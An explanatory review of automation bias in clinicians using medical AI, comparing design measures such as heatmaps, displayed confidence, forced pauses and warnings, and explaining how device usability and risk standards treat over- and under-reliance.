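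If clinicians reject wrong and correct outputs at the same rates as the software becomes more accurate, their rejections prevent fewer errors and cause more. For example, a clinician making yes/no decisions might reject 60% of wrong outputs and 10% of correct ones. When the software is right 80% of the time, those rejections prevent 120 errors per 1,000 patients and cause 80. When it is right 95% of the time, they prevent 30 and cause 95.

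The dermatology study shows the same imbalance. When only the physician or only the AI was right at first, physicians kept their correct answer against wrong advice 31 times and did not follow correct advice 61 times. That much resistance would be justified on safety grounds only if each correct answer they kept mattered about twice as much as each correction they missed.

One proposed remedy is to divide cases between AI and clinicians. According to *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, Pranav Rajpurkar, one of Agarwal's coauthors, suggested letting AI read the cases it is confident about and leaving the rest to clinicians, who would see its advice only when they were unsure. Agarwal and colleagues likewise calculated that most cases should go either to the radiologist alone or to the AI alone, although they found that many more would benefit from joint reading if radiologists combined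 the evidence correctly. Dividing the cases would prevent radiologists from misusing the predictions, but it would remove the human check when the AI is confidently wrong.

Evidence from live care doesn't settle the dispute. iAfrica reports that in the earlier Kenyan study, reviewers judged two deaths potentially preventable if clinicians had followed the alerts, and that in one case the clinicians had ignored several red alerts. But in the later trial, 2.2% of patients with AI-assisted clinicians had a treatment failure within 14 days, compared with 2.0% of the others, and the adjusted difference was not significant. Agweyu and colleagues considered a large benefit unlikely but could not rule out a small one. Clinicians fully followed only about a fifth of the reviewed alerts, so the trial doesn't show how patients would have fared if clinicians had followed more of them.

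## Design measures meant to correct reliance, and how well they work

If the Kenyan clinicians had followed more red alerts without getting better at judging them, they would have followed more of the wrong ones too. Designers can try to correct reliance by changing how readily clinicians accept output in general, or by helping them tell right output from wrong.

A general warning, like the one in the earlier worked example, mostly lowers acceptance of correct output (*a*) and of wrong output (*b*) together. To widen the gap between the two rates, a measure has to add information about the particular case or get clinicians to use what they already know. In a yes/no decision where both mistakes do equal harm, a measure that lowers both rates improves accuracy only if

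(1 − *p*) × (fall in *b*) > *p* × (fall in *a*)

where *p* is the share of outputs that are right. With software that is right 95% of the time, losing one point of *a* cancels a gain of 19 points on *b*.

### Explanations and heatmaps

A heatmap colours the parts of an image that most influenced the software's prediction. If it highlights something irrelevant, the clinician should notice and reject the prediction. In the checking formula, an explanation is meant to reduce the effort of a check or make it more likely to catch an error.

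*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known medical test of this idea. The researchers gave 457 hospital clinicians written cases of acute respiratory failure with chest X-rays, and asked how likely each of three causes was: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Each clinician saw two cases without AI, three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a systematically biased one. About half of the clinicians also saw image explanations. Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%.

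| Change from unaided accuracy | Prediction only | Prediction with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

With the biased model, the explanations recovered only 2.3 points, which could be chance (95% interval −2.7 to 7.2). The experiment doesn't rule out a useful effect, since a benefit at the top of that range would undo more than half the harm. Some explanations should have been easy to act on because, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, they highlighted plainly irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. But a coloured patch over a bone shows which area mattered to the prediction without showing why, and a busy clinician may not work out that the model is reacting to age.

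Later research has not clearly shown that heatmaps reduce over-reliance. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of imaging AI. Heatmaps and similar methods often improved clinicians' opinions of the software, but their effect on decisions and automation bias was less clear. Explanations that used similar example cases or recognisable medical concepts did better in several studies. The reviewers consider this evidence fragile, and they rated every study with fewer than ten clinicians at high risk of bias.

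Written explanations give the clinician more to check. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 US radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases. One group worked without AI, and the other three saw GPT-4's output in different formats. The ranges below cover cases with both correct and incorrect explanations.

| What the radiologists saw | GPT-4's diagnosis was right | Followed it when right | Followed it when wrong |
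|---|---|---|---|
| A diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses (figures for the first) | 65% | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 91–94% | 30% |

Radiologists who saw the model's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only its diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists spot the model's errors. Their figures fit that conclusion poorly, because radiologists who saw the reasoning accepted more correct diagnoses but followed wrong ones about as often as those who saw only the diagnosis.

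The reasoning group also received better advice, since GPT-4 was right more often when it wrote out its steps. A regression that adjusted for this still favoured the reasoning format, but the advantage was no longer statistically significant among cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong.

The ranked list did the most harm. A list of five named options can look complete, so a radiologist may stop considering anything else. The result is awkward for designers because listing alternatives is often suggested as a way to keep clinicians open-minded.

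Reading the reasoning also adds about half a minute per case at 250 words a minute, because it averaged 189 words, compared with 63 for the diagnosis alone.

The effort needed to check an AI's answer may explain why results differ so much. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem unaided. A mark on a blood vessel meets that condition, but a paragraph about a rare disease may not, because the reader needs to know the disease to judge the paragraph.

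An explanation that people can't check may make them more confident without making them more accurate. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered alone, then saw an AI answer, then an explanation. After the explanation, accuracy went from 49.8% to 48.8%, while average confidence rose from 3.61 to 3.81.

*Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) reports more encouraging results. Physicians ranked outputs from agentic and non-agentic versions of the same AI model, and over-reliance and aversion were both less common with the agentic version. In 50 cases physicians rejected the agentic version's reasoning as circular or invented, and in 49 of those they also rejected its conclusion. However, they were ranking outputs rather than treating patients, and bad reasoning can still lead to a correct conclusion.

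### Displayed confidence

Software can attach a confidence level to each output, as a percentage or through hedged wording, so that clinicians trust the doubtful outputs less and spend their checking time on them. This requires calibrated confidence, meaning that outputs labelled 70% are right about 70% of the time. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) points out that modern neural networks are often not well calibrated, and that many of their high-confidence predictions are wrong.

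The same paper cites medical research in which AI advice led to more accurate diagnoses when it included confidence scores. In its own question-answering experiment, however, confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched answers. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes earlier work in which confidence scores brought people's trust closer to the model's real performance but did not by themselves improve joint decisions. Raees and Papangelis list displayed uncertainty among the measures that had no effect on appropriate reliance.

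A warning about a difficult case is useful only to someone who has a better answer. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment in which people struggled with the same cases on which the AI had low confidence. If a scan is blurred, the software may correctly report 55% confidence, but the radiologist will be no better able to read it. In a study the paper also describes, hedged wording made people generally less confident and less willing to accept answers, but no more accurate.

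*Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* cites a 2022 study in which people made more accurate decisions when the AI appeared more confident than it should have been. If the AI is more accurate than its users and they tend to ignore it, anything that makes them accept its advice more often will raise their accuracy, but it will also make them more likely to accept the AI's errors.

### Deciding first, waiting or asking for the advice

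Cognitive forcing functions interrupt a quick decision and make the person think the case through. Clinicians used them before AI, in the form of checklists and diagnostic time-outs.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, adapted the idea for AI advice. They analysed results from 199 online participants, who looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly in three-quarters of the questions. Two ordinary designs showed the advice and an explanation immediately, and one also showed a confidence figure when the AI was unsure. Of the three forcing designs, one made participants answer before seeing the advice, one made them wait 30 seconds for it, and one made them click a button to see it.

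| | No AI | Ordinary designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the wrong advice | n/a | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs more than tripled the share of right answers when the AI was wrong, but participants working without the AI still did far better on those questions. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so participants must have benefited less from correct advice. Three of every 12 scored questions had wrong advice, and the averages imply that accuracy on the other nine fell from about 72% to 67%. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) also describes the forcing designs as reducing reliance on correct predictions.

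Forcing therefore made people somewhat better at telling good AI advice from bad, but also less willing to follow AI advice in general. If the AI were wrong 5% of the time instead of 25%, the same changes would lower overall accuracy by nearly four points. This estimate is rough because it depends on a small difference between rounded averages.

The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer one. Participants found them more complex than the ordinary designs. The more participants liked or trusted a design, the worse they tended to do when the AI was wrong, so a manufacturer that chose an interface by user ratings could easily choose a less safe one.

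The designs may also help some people more than others. People who enjoy effortful thinking became significantly better at choosing both the right ingredient and its best replacement when the AI was wrong, while others did not improve significantly. Both groups improved by similar amounts on the simpler task of finding the ingredient.

Later results conflict. Raees and Papangelis classify cognitive forcing as having positive effects. But *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment with 373 people on psychiatric violence risk in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people who least enjoy effortful thinking. Assessing a stranger's risk of violence is much harder than finding the bread on a plate, and making people think longer helps only if they can reach a better answer that way.

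Having doctors decide before they see the AI's opinion is the most natural forcing design for medicine, but the medical evidence does not clearly favour it. Physicians in the trial by Everett and colleagues did no better when they gave their opinion first than when they saw the AI's first. Spitzer and colleagues cite research on diagnostic software in which early suggestions improved accuracy, but those given after doctors had formed a hypothesis helped little.

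Giving an answer before seeing the AI's advice makes people defend that answer, which helps only if it is right. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, each one-point rise in initial confidence was associated with 42% lower odds of adopting conflicting advice. Advice that agrees with the first answer also carries a risk. *What's the Difference?* (2026), a study of lay people diagnosing themselves, found that their confidence rose when the AI confirmed their diagnosis and that they often changed their minds when it contradicted them. The study concluded that whether the advice agreed with them mattered more than its accuracy.

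Radiology residents in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* also read mammograms before seeing the AI's assessment. When they changed a mammogram's BI-RADS category, they gave mixed reasons, including that they had overlooked a finding. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was that they trusted the AI over their own first judgement, so an independent first reading does not guarantee that clinicians will look at the image again after seeing the AI's assessment.

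Readers who see the AI's opinion first do not always defer to it. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers had about twice the odds of reaching the right decision after a wrong AI opinion as after a wrong human one. Final accuracy was still lower with the AI as first reader (80.8%) than with a human (85.0%), because the AI wrongly flagged more healthy women.

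Requiring clinicians to decide before they see the software's output can use up the time the software was supposed to save. The residents in the aneurysm study saved about a minute per scan with the software. If they had to finish an unaided reading before seeing any marks, they would lose that saving and need extra time to review the marks. A 30-second delay on each of 100 scans adds up to 50 minutes, although a radiologist can use the delay to read the scan.

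### Showing less advice

Software can also withhold its weakest advice so that nobody can follow it. It may do this silently or display a notice that it is abstaining.

Software can hide the outputs with the lowest confidence scores. If 100 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, and the software hides 150 that include 60 of these errors, clinicians will see only 40 wrong outputs among the remaining 850. They will also lose 90 correct outputs, probably on difficult cases where help would have been useful. *Just how sure are you?* (2026) argues for such a filter for questions about medical images, with a cut-off of 6 on a ten-point confidence scale. The study analysed model output and did not involve clinicians.

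The 2025 experiment tested selective prediction on 259 clinicians, its intended users, and hiding unreliable predictions reduced the harm from automation bias overall. The filter needs a reliable confidence score because it can't remove errors that the software makes with high confidence. It also leaves fewer errors for clinicians to find, which gives them less reason to check the predictions they see.

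Clinicians may also take the absence of a prompt as reassurance, as mammogram readers in Alberdi's study seem to have done when the software missed a cancer. An interface should therefore distinguish "found nothing" from "cannot assess this scan". Even then, clinicians may interpret "cannot assess" as a hint about the patient instead of treating the case as they would without AI.

A gentler option is to show a finding without telling the user what to do. In *Just Following AI Orders*, a 2022 experiment, clinicians and lay people chose between medical and police help for people in a mental health crisis. A biased algorithm's direct recommendations led them to choose the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. In the alternative design, described in MIT EECS's *Subtle biases in AI can influence emergency decisions*, the system showed a flag when it predicted a risk of violence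 and nothing when it rated the risk as small. With these flags, participants' decisions stayed as unbiased as they were without advice.

Users had to decide for themselves what the flagged risk implied, which may have made them think more independently. The flag may also have been easier to ignore. If so, a flag would weaken good advice as well, and an experiment on the harm from biased advice can't show whether it does.

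### Warnings and training

A warning is the easiest measure to add. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), 175 students sorted images of tissue samples with help from an AI that made systematic errors. Students told that the AI was wrong 20% of the time followed fewer of its errors than students told that it was right 80% of the time, although the two statements are equivalent. The paper also cites two studies by Kim and Song in which being given either figure made people less likely to accept advice, and the framing made no difference.

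The students then sorted 25 more samples without the AI. In earlier work with this task, people had kept making the AI's characteristic mistakes after it was removed. Stressing the AI's error rate reduced this carry-over. In a second experiment, a general warning about AI errors and bias also reduced it. In a third experiment, people who had both the AI and a warning still made more errors than people who had no AI.

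Participants judged whether a sample had more dark or light cells, which people can do well unaided, so they lost little by distrusting the AI. A clinician reading a difficult scan with a good detector would lose more. The result is therefore weak evidence of whether the same warning would help in a hospital.

So far there is only weak evidence that training improves discrimination, although it could in principle do so by teaching clinicians which errors to look for. Skitka's lesson on commission and omission errors reduced only commission errors, and the physicians in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* still followed planted errors after 20 hours of instruction. Buçinca and colleagues cite studies of diagnosis in which forcing functions, which act at the moment of decision, improved accuracy more than education did.

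### The 2026 trial of a benchmark figure and a traffic light

After that trial, the same team tested whether a display could protect physicians from automation bias where training had not. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, by Qazi, Ali and colleagues, reports a randomised trial with 72 physicians. A nudge steers people by changing how choices appear, without removing any option. The trial's registration required participants to have at least ten hours of training in using language models, including how to evaluate their output.

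As in the 2025 trial, physicians had about 75 minutes to work through six written cases, and the advice on three of them contained planted errors. ChatGPT-5.1 produced all the recommendations in advance. Physicians could choose whether to consult each one but could not question the chatbot, so skill at writing prompts made no difference.

The control group saw the recommendations alone. The other group also saw two cues:

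- **A benchmark figure** at the top of the panel gave ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical datasets. It was meant to remind physicians that the model makes mistakes.
- **A traffic light with a numerical rating** showed how much confidence three language models had, on average, in that particular recommendation.

According to the trial's registration, the three rating models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1. The light was red if their average confidence was below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, orange if it was at or above that figure but under 100%, and green only at 100%. Even a green light came with a standard safety warning.

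Blinded reviewers again scored the physicians' diagnostic reasoning. Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9, P = 0.016). The benefit is unlikely to be due to chance, but it could be as small as one or two points.

The published abstract gives only this combined difference, without separate results for cases with correct advice and cases with wrong advice. With three cases of each kind, very different effects could produce the same average. The rows below are invented examples.

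| Effect on cases with wrong advice | Effect on cases with correct advice | Average in the trial | Average if 1 output in 20 is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| +15.2 | 0 | +7.6 | +0.8 |
| +7.6 | +7.6 | +7.6 | +7.6 |
| +25.2 | −10.0 | +7.6 | −8.2 |

The trial's main result is consistent with both the first row, where physicians became better at spotting errors, and the last, where they became suspicious of everything. The registration lists the effect under each colour of light as a secondary question, and the answer would help to distinguish these two possibilities.

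The trial tested the two cues together, so their separate effects are unknown. The benchmark figure is the same for every case, so by itself it can only raise or lower acceptance overall. Any improvement in discrimination probably comes from the light. The trial also had no group without AI, so it can't show whether physicians with the cues did better than they would have alone.

The cues take seconds to read, which is an advantage over a forced pause, but the hospital would have to pay for three extra model ratings per recommendation.

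### When the rating itself is wrong

A traffic light can be red for a correct recommendation or green for a wrong one. A mistaken green light is more dangerous, because it gives the physician a second apparent reason to accept the error.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, and a physician without the light accepts 35 of them. With the light, the physician accepts 30% of the wrong recommendations marked red and 95% of those marked orange or green. If the light is red for 40 of the 50, the physician accepts about 22 wrong recommendations. If it is red for only 15, the physician accepts about 38, more than without the light. On these assumptions, the light has to be red for at least 20 of the 50 to reduce the number of wrong recommendations the physician accepts.

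If the light is also red for 10% of the 950 correct recommendations, 95 of its 135 red signals will be false alarms, and physicians may learn to ignore red.

The trial may have made the light look more reliable than it would be in use, because people planted the errors in ChatGPT's text. GPT-5.1, which supplied a third of the rating, already treats the errors ChatGPT makes naturally as plausible. The other two models may miss some of the same errors because they were trained on much of the same published material. All three could then give high confidence to the same mistake.

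Averaging can also hide a useful warning. If the benchmark accuracy is 90% and the models give ratings of 100%, 100% and 75%, the average is about 92% and the light is orange. A physician who saw only the colour and the average would not know that one model gave a much lower rating, or why.

The dermatology experiment by Chanda and colleagues gives the best indication of how physicians react to a misleading signal. Apparent support from the cited passages was informative, since the AI was right on 92.9% of questions where most of the raters found a supporting passage and on 65.8% of the others. A more reliable signal gives physicians more reason to believe it even when it is wrong. In the experiment, when a passage seemed to support a wrong answer, physicians usually gave up their own correct one.

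Explaining the uncertainty does not reliably solve this problem. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five medical experts answered three questions about blood-cell classifications that were wrong but had low uncertainty scores. Adding an explanation of the uncertainty had mixed effects on their confidence. The study is so small that it can only suggest the problem exists.

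### How the measures compare

Time costs in the table are estimates, except for the 30-second wait and the hours of training.

| Measure | Intended mechanism | Best evidence | Effect when advice is wrong | Effect when advice is correct | Cost in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps | Expose a prediction with an irrelevant basis | Jabbour and colleagues: 457 clinicians | Recovered 2.3 of 11.3 lost points, possibly by chance | Gain over unaided work was 4.4 points, compared with 2.9 without heatmaps | Seconds |
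| Step-by-step reasoning | Gives the clinician steps to check | Spitzer and colleagues: 101 radiologists | Little change in how often radiologists followed it | Radiologists followed it somewhat more often | About 30 seconds of reading |
| Displayed confidence | Directs checking to doubtful output | Raees and Papangelis: review of experiments, mostly with lay people | No clear effect | No clear effect | Seconds |
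| Deciding first, waiting or asking for advice | Makes the user think before accepting | Buçinca and colleagues: 199 lay people | Following fell from 64% to 48% | Accuracy fell by about 5 points (estimate) | 30 seconds for the wait; a full unaided reading for deciding first |
| Selected advice or abstention | Removes the least reliable output | 2025 selective-prediction experiment: 259 clinicians | Less harm overall | Clinicians lose any correct advice that the software hides | Full unaided work on hidden cases |
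| Flags instead of instructions | Leave the user to decide what to do | *Just Following AI Orders*: clinicians and lay people | Decisions stayed unbiased | Unknown; flags may be easier to ignore | Almost none |
| Warnings | Lower expectations of the AI | Vicente and Matute: three experiments in a simulated medical task | Fewer errors copied, but more errors than without AI | Unclear; acceptance may fall | Seconds |
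| Training | Teaches users how the AI fails | 2025 trial of planted errors: 44 physicians, all trained | Trained physicians still followed errors | Unknown | 20 hours in that trial |
| Benchmark figure and traffic light | Lower expectations and mark doubtful cases | 2026 nudge trial: 72 physicians | Not reported separately; scores rose 7.6 points over all cases | Not reported separately | Seconds |

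## How usability engineering handles reliance as a use-related risk

A manufacturer that adds a traffic light or a forced pause to its software still has to show that clinicians can use the finished product safely. Three documents describe how to do this. ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices, defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. IEC 62366-1, *Medical devices* (International Electrotechnical Commission, 2015), covers the risks that arise when people use a device. The FDA's human factors guidance recommends much the same process to manufacturers that sell in the US.

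The FDA revised its 2016 guidance in August 2026. According to Emergo by UL's *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026), the revision aligned the FDA's terms with the two standards but did not change its core expectations. The detailed explanations in the 2016 text are therefore still a good guide to the process.

The manufacturer describes the users and settings, lists the users' tasks, and works out which errors are possible and what harm each could cause. It then identifies the critical tasks, designs controls, tests early versions and validates the final one. Hypothetical software that flags suspected brain bleeds can illustrate how each step addresses over-reliance and under-reliance.

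### Users, settings and tasks

In this invented example, software analyses every CT head scan in a hospital. If it detects a possible bleed, it moves the scan to the top of the radiologist's worklist, adds a red flag and marks the suspicious area. Otherwise the worklist shows "no bleed flagged". Of every 1,000 scans, 100 show a bleed, and the software flags 90 of them. It also flags 90 of the 900 scans without a bleed. Half of its flags are therefore false, and 10 of the 820 unflagged scans show a bleed.

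Under IEC 62366-1, the manufacturer starts with a "use specification", which describes who will use the device, where and for what. Radiologists are the main users, but at night an emergency doctor may act on a flag before the radiologist has written a report. The FDA treats groups of users as distinct if their tasks or expertise differ enough to affect how they use the device, so this product has two user groups. The setting includes night shifts, interruptions and a queue of waiting patients. If the manufacturer omits these conditions from the specification, it may later test the software on rested radiologists in a quiet room.

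The next stage is a task analysis, which breaks use of the device into small steps. In the FDA's example, a blood glucose meter, the last three steps are reading the displayed value, interpreting it, and deciding what to do. For the bleed software, the steps might be to notice the flag, open the scan, examine the marked area, search the rest of the scan, decide whether there is a bleed, and act.

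The manufacturer can look for possible errors by starting with the user's actions and working out how each could go wrong (failure mode and effects analysis), or by starting with a hazard and working back to its causes (fault tree analysis). Fault tree analysis is particularly useful for omission errors. A radiologist who overlooks a bleed on an unflagged scan still opens, reads and signs it, so none of these actions looks wrong. A team that starts with the hazard, a patient sent home with a bleed, is more likely to find the error.

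Manufacturers should also look for known problems with similar devices. The FDA suggests sources including complaint files, journal articles and its public database of device incidents. The mammography experiments by Alberdi and Taib were published in journals, so a manufacturer of detection software could not reasonably call omission errors unforeseeable.

### Two rows of the risk analysis

The manufacturer records the results in a use-related risk analysis, a table with one row for each possible error. The version below uses the headings from *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (Fiala and Maiorana, 2026), by two FDA specialists. The headings run down the side, so each error has a column instead of a row.

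| Heading | Accepting a false negative | Dismissing a true alert |
|---|---|---|
| User task | Search an unflagged scan for bleeding | Examine the marked area and decide whether it shows a bleed |
| Possible use error | Searches too briefly, or discounts a faint sign, because there is no flag | Dismisses the flag with little or no inspection, because many earlier flags were false |
| Hazardous situation | A patient with a bleed has a report that says the scan is normal | A patient with a bleed waits in the ordinary queue, or has a report that says the scan is normal |
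| Potential harm | Bleeding continues without treatment, or a doctor prescribes a blood thinner; brain damage or death | Treatment starts late or not at all; brain damage or death |
| Severity | Highest level | Highest level |
| Critical task | Yes | Yes |
| Risk control measures | Better detection; no "all clear" wording in the worklist; stated miss rate; training | Fewer false flags; a prompt if the user dismisses a flag without opening the marked image; training |
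| Validation method | Simulated reading session that includes visible bleeds the software missed | Simulated reading session that includes true flags after a run of false ones |

A task is critical if getting it wrong could cause serious harm, however rarely that happens. The manufacturer therefore can't leave out the false negative just because only one unflagged scan in 82 contains a bleed. Rarity may even make users more likely to err when the AI does miss a bleed. An earlier FDA guidance, *Medical Device Use-Safety* (Kaye and Crowley, 2000), warned that users are often less able to react appropriately to infrequent situations.

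The manufacturer cannot use severity to choose between the two rows, because both errors can kill. It needs to know how often each error happens, which becomes a problem in the later steps.

### Whether accepting a wrong output is a use error

Suppose the software fails to flag a scan that contains a visible bleed, and a radiologist signs it off. The software displayed its result clearly, the radiologist read it correctly, and every control worked as designed. It isn't obvious that this is a use error rather than just a wrong output.

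Under the FDA's 2016 definition, a use error must meet four conditions: the user does something the manufacturer did not expect, the result differs from what the user expected, a device failure is not the only cause, and harm could follow. The radiologist did not expect to miss a bleed, and the patient could be harmed. The software's miss was not the only cause, because the bleed was visible on the screen. If the software's specification allows it to miss one bleed in ten, the miss is arguably not a device failure at all.

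The condition about what the manufacturer expected is difficult to apply. If the instructions tell radiologists to search every scan fully, a brief search departs from them. But if the manufacturer advertises that radiologists can spend less time on unflagged scans, it expected brief searches, and the missed bleed looks more like a limit on the software's accuracy. A manufacturer could therefore influence how a missed bleed is classified by how it words its claims.

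Under the IEC's definition of use error, quoted in *Human Factors Standards and the Hard Human Factor Problems* (Strigini and Gadala, 2020), the result need only differ from what the manufacturer intended or what the user expected. A missed bleed differs from both, whatever the manufacturer advertised about reading time.

An earlier edition of the standard, IEC's *Medical devices* (2007), did not apply to clinical decisions about the use of a device. This gave some support to an objection manufacturers might raise, that reading a scan is clinical judgement and therefore the doctor's responsibility. In the IEC's summary of the 2015 edition, the scope instead depends on the type of use. The process covers the risks of correct use and of use errors, but it can only identify the risks of abnormal use.

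The FDA's documents also weigh against the objection. The agency's glucose meter example includes interpreting a result and deciding what to do. Kaye and Crowley listed misdiagnosis and failure to act on information from a monitor among the hazards that often result from device use.

Dismissing a true alert is a clearer case. In a hypothetical example in the 2016 guidance, a user ignores a genuine overheating warning after repeated false alarms. The FDA classes this as a task failure that could cause serious injury, and its first suggested control is to reduce false alarms.

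The classification matters because it determines what the manufacturer tests. If accepting a false negative counts as a use error on a critical task, the validation test has to show participants false negatives. If it counts only as a limit on the software's accuracy, ISO 14971 still applies, but the manufacturer can address the risk by running the software on stored scans and measuring how many bleeds it finds. The usability test could then contain only correct outputs, and would mostly check whether participants notice the flag and find the right buttons. The product could pass both tests without anyone measuring how many bleeds radiologists overlook when the software misses them.

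Strigini and Gadala think the usability standards encourage this kind of blind spot. IEC 62366-1 defines usability as a characteristic of the user interface, and its companion guide attributes many use errors to interface design. In one of the guide's examples, a user disregards a low-battery symbol that is not prominent enough. But the user may have seen it and learned from experience that such warnings can wait. In that case, a more prominent symbol would not help and could make the problem worse. Strigini and Gadala also cite a review suggesting that automation bias and similar effects influenced as many as 6–11% of users' decisions with medical devices.

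They still think it plausible that the standards have reduced risks to patients, and they acknowledge that the documents mention causes other than the interface. The FDA also defines an interface fairly broadly. According to Research Collective, the 2026 version lists alarms and device logic as examples, so the threshold at which the bleed software raises a flag is arguably part of the interface too.

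A sensible rule would count accepting the software's false negative as a use error if radiologists without the software would usually have found the bleed. A manufacturer can't apply this rule to one radiologist reading one scan, but it can apply it to a set of scans by having a second group of radiologists read the same scans without the software.

### Controls in order of preference

ISO 14971 ranks three kinds of risk control. The manufacturer should first try to make the design itself safe, then add protective measures such as interlocks and alerts, and use written information and training last. One hazard may need several controls.

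One of the FDA's examples of safe design is to automate functions in which people are prone to error. That works well for a dose calculation that the machine always gets right. Automating bleed detection reduces the errors that radiologists make alone, but this preferred kind of risk control can also lead them to over-rely on the device.

Other design changes affect both rows of the analysis at once. Suppose the manufacturer raises the threshold for a flag, so that false flags fall from 90 to 45 per 1,000 scans but the software misses 15 bleeds instead of 10. If radiologists overlook 40% of the bleeds that the software misses and dismiss 10% of true flags, the old threshold leaves 13 patients with an overlooked bleed (4 + 9). With the new threshold, the total depends on how radiologists respond to having fewer false flags:

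- If they now dismiss only 5% of true flags, about 10 patients have an overlooked bleed.
- If they still dismiss 10%, the number rises to between 14 and 15.

The dismissal rate has to fall to about 8% for the change to break even. Strigini and Gadala criticise the IEC's alarm standard for asking designers to minimise both false alarms and missed events without making this trade-off clear. They also note that designers sometimes make an alarm more sensitive and then find that users' decisions have become less sensitive.

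Another possible design change is to remove the words "no bleed flagged" from the worklist. This would stop radiologists from sorting scans by an apparent all-clear, as some in the German screening programme did with "normal" labels, but they could still notice which scans had no flag.

Protective measures are much better suited to dismissed alerts than to false negatives. The software can detect that a radiologist has dismissed a flag without opening the marked image, and display a prompt. It can't identify which unflagged scans contain a bleed it has missed, so any safeguard has to apply to all 820 unflagged scans to protect 10 patients. For example, the software could require radiologists to scroll through every image before signing. If this adds 20 seconds per scan, it takes about four and a half hours per 1,000 scans, or 27 minutes for each missed bleed. Radiologists can also scroll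 without looking carefully.

The manufacturer can also state in the instructions that the software misses one bleed in ten, and train radiologists to search unflagged scans fully. The FDA ranks such measures last because users have to remember the information or look it up. The weak experimental results for warnings and training support that ranking. If serious errors appear in the validation test, the FDA does not accept a promise of better instructions or extra training unless the manufacturer has data showing that these work.

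### What the machine-learning guides add

General risk standards were not written with algorithms in mind, so standards bodies have produced supplements. One is AAMI 34971, *Application of BS EN ISO 14971 to machine learning in artificial intelligence* (2023), from the British Standards Institution (BSI) and the US Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI). It goes through the existing steps of ISO 14971 and describes risks that machine learning creates or increases, including those from poor data, bias and faulty training, with examples of hazards and possible controls. It adds no new steps or requirements.

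One of its examples is an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies partly by the snow behind the wolves. The bleed software could make a similar mistake if most of the bleeds in its training data came from one hospital's emergency scanner. It might then flag too many scans from that machine and miss bleeds on others. The manufacturer would have to treat this as a data problem, but it would also affect reliance, because a radiologist who had learned to trust the software on one scanner would misjudge its accuracy on another.

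AAMI 34971 has since become the basis for ISO/TS 24971-2, an international document published in June 2026. NSF's *Medical device manufacturers working with machine learning finally have an ISO-level companion* (2026) reports that the ISO document's table of example hazards includes overtrust. This listing makes it harder for a manufacturer to argue that over-reliance is unrelated to device risk. But NSF also finds that the document usually doesn't explain how to measure the risks it names, so a manufacturer could list overtrust, add a warning as the control, and never find out whether the warning worked.

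According to ISO (2026), the new document does not apply to devices that use large language models or generative AI, so it would cover the bleed flag but not a tool that drafts the scan report. NSF considers it unclear whether this exclusion covers hybrid products, such as a language model that can only choose from a fixed set of categories.

Usability guidance specifically for AI is still being developed. *Medical devices*, a project entry from the German standards body DIN, lists August 2026 as the start of work on a committee draft of IEC TS 62366-3. In the meantime, manufacturers can consult a position paper by specialists at several device companies and consultancies, *Usability Engineering for Medical Devices using Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Technology* (2024), which applies IEC 62366-1 to AI step by step.

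### Testing early versions

While the design can still change, the manufacturer runs formative evaluations to find weaknesses in the interface and errors that nobody anticipated. It can use sketches or prototypes, choose the sample size and test its own employees, although they may know the product too well or hesitate to criticise it.

In a cognitive walk-through, participants explain their thinking as they use the device. Suppose six radiologists try a prototype of the bleed software, and three take "no bleed flagged" to mean the software has ruled out a bleed. The manufacturer could change the wording the same week. The walk-through is less useful for finding out how thoroughly radiologists search an unflagged scan, because people explaining each step to an observer will probably search more carefully than usual.

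Simulated use is better for that purpose because participants work more naturally on realistic cases. The FDA also suggests capturing data automatically when actions are too quick or subtle to observe. For the bleed software, this could include eye-tracking and a record of which images the radiologist opened.

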